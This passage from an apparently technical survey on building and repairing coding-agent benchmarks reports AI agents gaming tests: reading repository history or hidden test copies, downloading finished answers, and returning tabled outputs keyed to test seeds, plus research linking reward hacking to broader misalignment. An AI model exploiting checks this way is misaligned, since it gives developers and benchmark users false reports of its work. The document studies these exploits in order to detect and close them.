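| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training tasks | 250 short Python problems | 4,889 repository tasks |
| Tasks flagged as accepting wrong solutions | 77 (31%) | All |
| Training runs per condition | 5 | Mostly 1 |
| Advantage of stronger tests | 0.20 points | At least 3.6 points |

Several of these differences could explain the results. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks with loose tests, so their experiment shows the effect at its strongest. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary training set, where perhaps 30% of the tasks have loose tests. In Zhang's experiment, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, but an audit found that only about half of those were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in the way they ran. Roughly 7% of the rewards therefore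 went to wrong code, close to the rate Rajan found in the SWE-smith data.

Training also improved Zhang's models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP problems, which left little room for their scores to differ. By comparison, the model that Liu and colleagues trained with the original tests gained about eight points on Verified. A difference of 0.74 points, the upper end of Zhang's interval, would be more than a quarter of the improvement on MBPP. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss in score for these models but not a substantial slowdown in learning.

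The effect on training also depends on the kind of mistake. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same sorts of wrong programs, and that the share of rewards going to wrong programs didn't grow during training. Nor did it grow for two other small models trained for twice as long, although a moderate rise could have gone undetected in one of them. On the problem where wrong code was most persistently rewarded, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. Each loose test let through its own set of bugs, so the model had no single trick to learn. By contrast, searching the repository's history works on every task where that history still contains the fix, which probably explains why that habit spread so quickly.

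In both experiments, weak tests made training results misleading, and a team that watched only the training reward would have chosen the weaker tests. In Zhang's experiment, the original tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the extra ones, with no matching gain on unseen problems. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight attempts passed. By step 250, the model trained with the original tests had finished 40.9% of its tasks this way, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with stronger tests, but it did worse on Verified.

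Neither experiment measured whether learning to exploit tests changes a model's behaviour outside programming. Zhang and Rajan both cite earlier work that found such an effect. Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly, pursuing things its developers didn't intend in other situations too. Zhang suggests that this depends on the model doing something recognisable as cheating, whereas the wrong MBPP programs looked like honest attempts. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

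Data from coding agents contain both kinds of wrong solution. One rewarded SWE-smith patch that Rajan examined made the code skip the exact place in a nested data structure that the test checked. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table the agent had written. Training on patches like these could therefore do harm that a coding score wouldn't show.

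## Admitting a task and repairing it after release

Checking a task before a training run takes few resources compared with retraining a model that has learned from a faulty task. Correcting a benchmark late also changes published scores. Designers therefore check tasks before admitting them. Since most mined candidates fail, the checks that use the fewest resources should come first.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

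| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail on the starting code | Tests that pass without any work | Tests that fail for an irrelevant reason |
| The reference solution passes every time | Broken images and very flaky tests | Tests that accept only that solution |
| The instruction covers everything the tests require | Missing names, messages and features | Details that seem too obvious to the reviewer to need stating |
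| Several different correct solutions pass | Overly strict tests | Valid approaches that nobody tried |
| Known wrong solutions fail | Low-coverage tests | Mistakes that nobody thought of |
| A search for the answer finds nothing | Later commits, leftover copies, open network routes | Routes the searcher didn't try, and fixes the model has memorised |
| Someone reads trial rollouts | Confusing instructions, tight time limits, unexpected shortcuts | Tricks that only a stronger model would find |

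Running the tests on the starting code and the reference solution takes minutes, or up to an hour with enough repetitions to catch flaky tests. Comparing the instruction with the tests takes a few model calls or a short review by an engineer. Someone has to write the alternative solutions, both correct and wrong. The leak search and the trial rollouts take an agent perhaps 15 minutes per attempt, and someone then has to read what it did.

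The early checks remove most candidates. In SWE-rebench V2, setup and the two basic runs eliminated 93% of candidates before Badertdinov and colleagues used any model judges. A corrected task has to repeat every check, starting with the first, because the correction can break something that had passed an earlier check.

### One task through the checks

Suppose the bill-splitting program also reads amounts that people type:

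```python
def parse_amount(text):
    return round(float(text) * 100)        # "12.50" becomes 1250 cents
```

A user writes: "The program crashes when I type 12,50. We write prices with a comma here. Please accept a comma wherever a point works now." The maintainers' fix turns commas into points. It also adds a new kind of error, `AmountError`, for text that isn't a number. These are their tests:

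```python
import pytest
from billing import AmountError, parse_amount

def test_comma():
    assert parse_amount("12,50") == 1250

def test_point():
    assert parse_amount("12.50") == 1250

def test_not_a_number():
    with pytest.raises(AmountError):
        parse_amount("twelve")
```

The tests fail on the starting code and pass with the reference solution. But in the log, even `test_point` fails at the start, because Python stops at the import line. The task then fails the comparison of instruction and tests, because the agent is never told to create `AmountError`.

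The user never asked for a new kind of error, so the designer changes the tests instead of naming `AmountError` in the instruction. The designer removes `AmountError` from the import line and makes the last test expect Python's standard `ValueError`, which the starting code already raises for "twelve". The reference solution still passes because its `AmountError` is a subclass of `ValueError`. Only `test_comma` now fails on the starting code.

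A colleague who hasn't seen the reference solution writes a fix that calculates the cents with whole numbers, and it passes too. The designer then asks a model for a patch that passes the tests with as little work as possible:

```python
def parse_amount(text):
    return int(text.replace(",", "").replace(".", ""))   # drops the separator
```

This patch passes all three tests, but it reads "12" as 12 cents and "12,5" as 125 cents. The task has failed the check with wrong solutions, so the designer adds a test:

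```python
def test_fewer_decimals():
    assert parse_amount("12,5") == 1250
    assert parse_amount("12") == 1200
```

The new test is fair because the starting code already handles "12" and "12.5" correctly, and the user asked for commas to work wherever points do. Both correct solutions pass it, and the wrong patch fails it. Since both corrections changed the tests, the designer repeats the two basic runs.

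An agent then searches the container for a copy of the fix and finds none. Six of eight trial rollouts pass. The other two accept a comma only when two digits follow it, so "12,5" still causes a crash. Those are real mistakes, so the designer admits the task.

### Judging tasks with models

Developers of large training sets use models for most of this work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how the company Reflection cut several million candidate tasks, covering all the subjects it trains models on, to nearly one million.

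Two rounds of judges read each software task without running it. In the first round, they see the instruction, reference solution, tests and test command. They check, for example, that the instruction doesn't depend on a discussion the agent can't read and that the test command can't report success by itself. If an instruction seems repairable, a model rewrites it and the judges assess it again.

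In the second round, the judges don't see the reference solution. They consider whether an agent could work out every tested requirement from the instruction and the repository, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete patch could pass. Each question goes to three separate model calls, and one unfavourable answer rejects the task.

Under this strict rule, the round would reject 37% of sound tasks if each of the nine calls wrongly flagged a sound task 5% of the time, independently of the others (1 − 0.95⁹). If each call independently detected a real fault half the time, three calls would catch 88% of such faults (1 − 0.5³). Calls to the same model often make the same mistakes, so both figures would probably be lower in practice. As with SpecGuard's inconclusive results, losing sound tasks matters less in a large training set than in a small benchmark.

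Reflection then uses agents that can run code. One looks for a reasonable implementation that the verifier rejects. Another lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to write an incomplete patch that passes. For terminal tasks, the team also runs the reference solution and a script that does nothing five times each. It also discards any of these tasks on which an adversarial agent manages to cheat.

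Badertdinov and colleagues measured how much such judges miss. They had models decide which issues were underspecified in the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that developers had labelled for OpenAI in 2024. With the prompt they chose for their pipeline, 83% of the issues the model flagged had also been marked unclear by the developers, but the model flagged only 10% of the issues the developers had marked. The published accuracy implies that the developers marked about 38% of all the issues, so filtering with this judge would lower the share of unclear issues only to about 36%. Some of the misses may have been borderline, because an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to mark an issue unclear.

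The pipeline keeps a task only if three different models all approve it. This rule removed 22% of the tasks that had passed the two basic runs, whereas the single judge would have flagged about 5% of the labelled tasks. The stricter rule probably explains part of the difference, though the newly mined issues may also have been less clear. Badertdinov and colleagues chose their prompt for its precision. Another prompt found 40% of the unclear issues, and 66% of its flags were right. It was arguably the better choice, given so many candidates.

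For CodeMidas, Ye and colleagues compare test results with a reviewing agent's judgment. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and the reviewing agent decides whether each solution does what the instruction asks. If its decision differs from the test result, the tests may have accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. The researchers reject the task when the review identifies a fault in the verifier. The method can't find errors that the reviewing agent and the tests both make.

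CodeMidas also uses adversarial rollouts, in which an agent tries to recover the deleted code instead of writing it. The agent must log commands and output as evidence for each suspected leak, and a separate reviewer checks them against the reference solution and tests before the task is dropped.

Filtering seems to help training. Ye and colleagues trained the same model separately on their 5,545 filtered tasks and on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered tasks scored 4.6 points higher on DeepSWE and 0.6 higher on SWE-bench Pro. Training on even 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than training on the 8,000 unfiltered ones. DeepSWE is small, so 4.6 points is only about five tasks. The unfiltered tasks also hadn't gone through the removal of leaked code or the repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't show which step helped.

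### Tasks that no model solves

As a last filter, Ye and colleagues have a strong model attempt each task several times and keep only the tasks it solves in some attempts but not all. They acknowledge that a task the model never solves may be faulty or just difficult. Reflection likewise discards terminal tasks that a strong model never solves in a set number of attempts, though it acknowledges in its report that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

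Dropping tasks that a model fails on every attempt does little harm to training at first, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails. But a few failures are weak evidence that a task is useless. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability 85%, and 32 attempts with probability 52%. It is better to set such tasks aside and try them again with the next model. Dropping them from a benchmark does more harm, because hard tasks leave room for better models to show improvement.

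Many unsolved tasks turn out to be faulty. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports on 27 repaired instructions. Every configuration tested on the original version failed 18 of those tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. One task, from the vulnerability scanner Vuls, required the agent to list installed macOS applications. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but agents answered "Sample.app" because the instruction said to preserve names as returned and never mentioned removing the ending. Once the instruction mentioned this, all five systems that attempted the task passed.

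In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found three tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, that none of the tested agents had solved. After repairs, the average pass rates were 53%, 23% and 7%. A solve-rate filter would have discarded all three tasks. The task with the 7% pass rate was evidently hard as well as faulty.

Several tests can help tell a faulty task from a hard one:

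- **Compare the failures.** If different agents make the same sensible choice and fail the same assertion, as with "Sample.app", the test is probably at fault. If they fail in different places, the task is more likely to be hard.
- **Add the suspected missing detail to the instruction.** A sudden rise in the pass rate suggests that the instruction was incomplete, unless the detail gives away the solution.
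- **Raise the limits.** In Buchanan and colleagues' runs, over half of the failed attempts had run out of time.
- **Have a programmer solve the task from the instruction alone.** This is the most expensive test but also the most conclusive.

Tasks that every attempt passes need checking too, since they may be easy, have poor tests or leak the answer. *AgentLens* (2026) examines "lucky passes", in which an agent succeeds through a poor process, such as repeated guessing or a partial fix that weak tests accept. Lucky passes made up 0.5% to 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model. Ten tasks accounted for 63% of the lucky passes, so reading a few passing attempts per task would quickly show which tasks to check more closely.

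### Repairing a released benchmark

The largest published repair is *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and retired 89, leaving 642. Two audits followed two initial rounds of cleaning. In one, a model compared each instruction with the tests and reference solution and flagged 161 tasks, which a person then reviewed. In the other, four agent configurations attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the comparison had missed.

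Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They had to cite a specific line in the task's files to support each decision. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution implemented the new version. The change stayed only if that implementation passed the hidden tests.

The table counts each task once, by its main fault:

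| Fault | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, overstates how many gave wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests and avoid running out of memory. The 15 repairs in the last row didn't correct a fault.

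However, the audits missed many flawed tasks. They led to 25 repairs and 22 retirements for requirements missing from the instruction, but a final review of the whole set found 94 more tasks to repair for the same reason. Even after these fixes, Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks and found 23 hackable. One reason may be that the engineers didn't write new tests, so they could only retire the tasks whose tests they recognised as weak.

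Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review, model audits and attempts to cheat it before release. Within months, it had more than 50 unresolved user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues revised 28 of its 89 tasks (31%) for version 2.1. In 16 of them, the instruction didn't match the tests. Twelve had stopped working as intended because a package, website or other external dependency had changed, and eight had unsuitable resource limits or other environment problems. Some tasks had more than one of these faults.

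Checks before release can't catch changes that happen afterwards. Model auditors also often disagreed about which tasks such changes had affected, so Buchanan and colleagues detect the problem by rerunning the reference solution. Maintainers could do this on a schedule at little cost. For tasks with tight limits, the rule in version 2.1 is to allow at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and tests need.

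The audit that helped find these faults had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, which implies that it flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the team revised. Both figures are probably too high, because the audit's findings influenced which tasks the team revised. In a separate check, people reviewed 34 tasks from other benchmarks. They confirmed 12 of the audit's 14 flags but also found faults that it had missed.

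The two projects differ on what to change when the instruction and tests disagree. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro leave the tests alone because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosen the test, to avoid giving away part of the solution. The better repair depends on whether a user would care about the requirement. One Terminal-Bench task required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, and the repaired instruction includes this rule. Loosening the test makes more sense for `AmountError`, which no user had asked for.

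*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a study of a software vulnerability benchmark, similarly recommends repairing whichever part is wrong. It warns that replacing a faulty reference version with a later one can bring in unrelated changes. Maintainers should therefore test the repaired task with inputs that ought to pass and others that ought to fail.

### Finding and closing routes to unearned passes

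A repair can remove one shortcut and leave another open. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't solve the task, and they call the share of passes that are unearned the integrity gap. Some unearned passes are honest but incomplete work that a weak verifier accepted. They count a violation only if the log shows what the agent exploited, that the exploit was deliberate, and that it affected or was meant to affect the grade.

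A program first searches each log for signs such as commands that read the repository's history. A model judge then classifies the pass, and a second judge tries to overturn the verdict. If the two judges disagree, another model decides. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31, and the judges matched their labels on all 31. This is encouraging, but it leaves out the eight harder cases, on which the researchers disagreed.

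On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 had at least one passing attempt that was a violation on 73% of 49 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on 68% of 104. The rates for newer models were 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better behaviour, because network and history access differed between runs. The newer models may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations.

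They also followed three repairs in detail. One task's configuration named the commit containing the fix, but the harness never read that field, so deleting the field would have had no effect, and the repair had to remove the commit from the image the agent used. In another task, the maintainers removed the commit, and the recorded command for reading it no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the image, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the maintainers removed the copy, new attempts included an honest pass, and none reached the protected files.

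The remaining task asked agents to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded the finished description from different places, so blocking one address would not have been enough. With the network closed, one of nine new attempts passed. Three cases are too few to show how often repairs fail, but they support repeating the old exploit after each repair, letting agents make new attempts, and confirming that at least one can still pass honestly.

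### Versions and old scores

Every repair creates a different benchmark. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases that identify each task's exact contents by digest, and a public changelog. Maintainers should also keep old releases available so others can reproduce earlier results.

If only the verifier changed, the maintainers can rescore old results by running the new version on stored patches. For example, the original SWE-bench Pro verifier couldn't add its hidden tests to one task if the agent had correctly updated a particular data file. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, this fault made the verifier fail 44 runs by two models. Regrading can correct such verdicts without new runs. If the instruction, image or network access changed, the agent might have worked differently, so the maintainers need a new run. That may be impossible if the developer has since withdrawn the model.

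Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the repaired version 2.1 to see how the repairs affected scores. The order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. But individual scores moved by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places. On average, a score of 60% on version 2.0 corresponded to about 64.5% on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than expected from this relationship, while the two weakest agents lost ground, so no formula can reliably convert an old score.

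Pass rates on individual tasks changed far more. The pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80% once its tests accepted valid solutions. On another, it fell from 53% to 37% because a broken environment had led the old verifier to accept wrong answers.

A fairer comparison would use only the 61 Terminal-Bench tasks that stayed the same, with identical settings. Such a comparison is harder for SWE-bench Pro because V2 changed the verifier for every task. The best score in OpenAI's audit of the original was 80.3%, and the best on V2 is 99.4%. The difference doesn't measure progress in programming because it also reflects repaired tasks, retired tasks and a closed network.

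Unofficial changes also make benchmark scores harder to compare. The AI company Z.ai published its own corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a three-hour limit, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory for every task, and editing several SWE-bench datasets. Such changes can be sensible, but two scores labelled "Terminal-Bench 2.0" may come from quite different tests.

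### What a published score should state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a score or repeat the run:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Task-set version and any local edits | Repairs moved Terminal-Bench scores by up to 12 points |
| Model, effort setting and harness version | One open-weight model, Inkling, scored from 84.1% to 91.6% on SWE-bench Pro V2 with different harnesses |
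| Time, processor and memory limits | A 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 mostly disappeared with more time |
| Network and history access | Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points when Cursor closed both |
| Attempts per task, margin of error and treatment of crashes | The same system can pass a task once and fail it the next time |
| Known error rates | A pass may be wrong and a failure may be correct |

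Repeated runs matter even on a large benchmark. In the maintainers' comparison of harnesses, which made one attempt at each of the 642 tasks in V2, the standard error was between 0.6 and 1.4 points. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

Luo and colleagues propose publishing the integrity gap beside the score. That covers wrong passes, but readers also need to know about correct solutions that failed. The most useful error rates come from a random sample of the model's own passes and failures, because a verifier can make different mistakes with different models. If a share *w* of the passes is wrong and a share *m* of the failures is correct, the true success rate is

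*p* = *q*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*)*m*,

where *q* is the published score. A complete statement for an invented benchmark might read:

> Model M, run at high effort in harness H 2.1, scored 64% on the 500 tasks of BillBench 1.2, with a 95% interval of 60–68%. We made no local edits to the tasks. The agent had one attempt per task, with 50 minutes, four processors and 8 GB of memory. It had no network access except to the model, and no access to commits after the base commit. We counted crashes after the agent's first command as failures. Reviewers read 50 random passes and 50 random failures, and found three wrong solutions among the passes and six correct ones among the failures.

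In the reviewers' sample, 6% of passes were wrong (*w*) and 12% of failures were correct solutions (*m*), so the estimated true rate is 0.64 × 0.94 + 0.36 × 0.12, or about 64.5%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel here, although the sample is too small to be sure. Plausible values range from 2% to 16% for *w* and from 6% to 24% for *m*.
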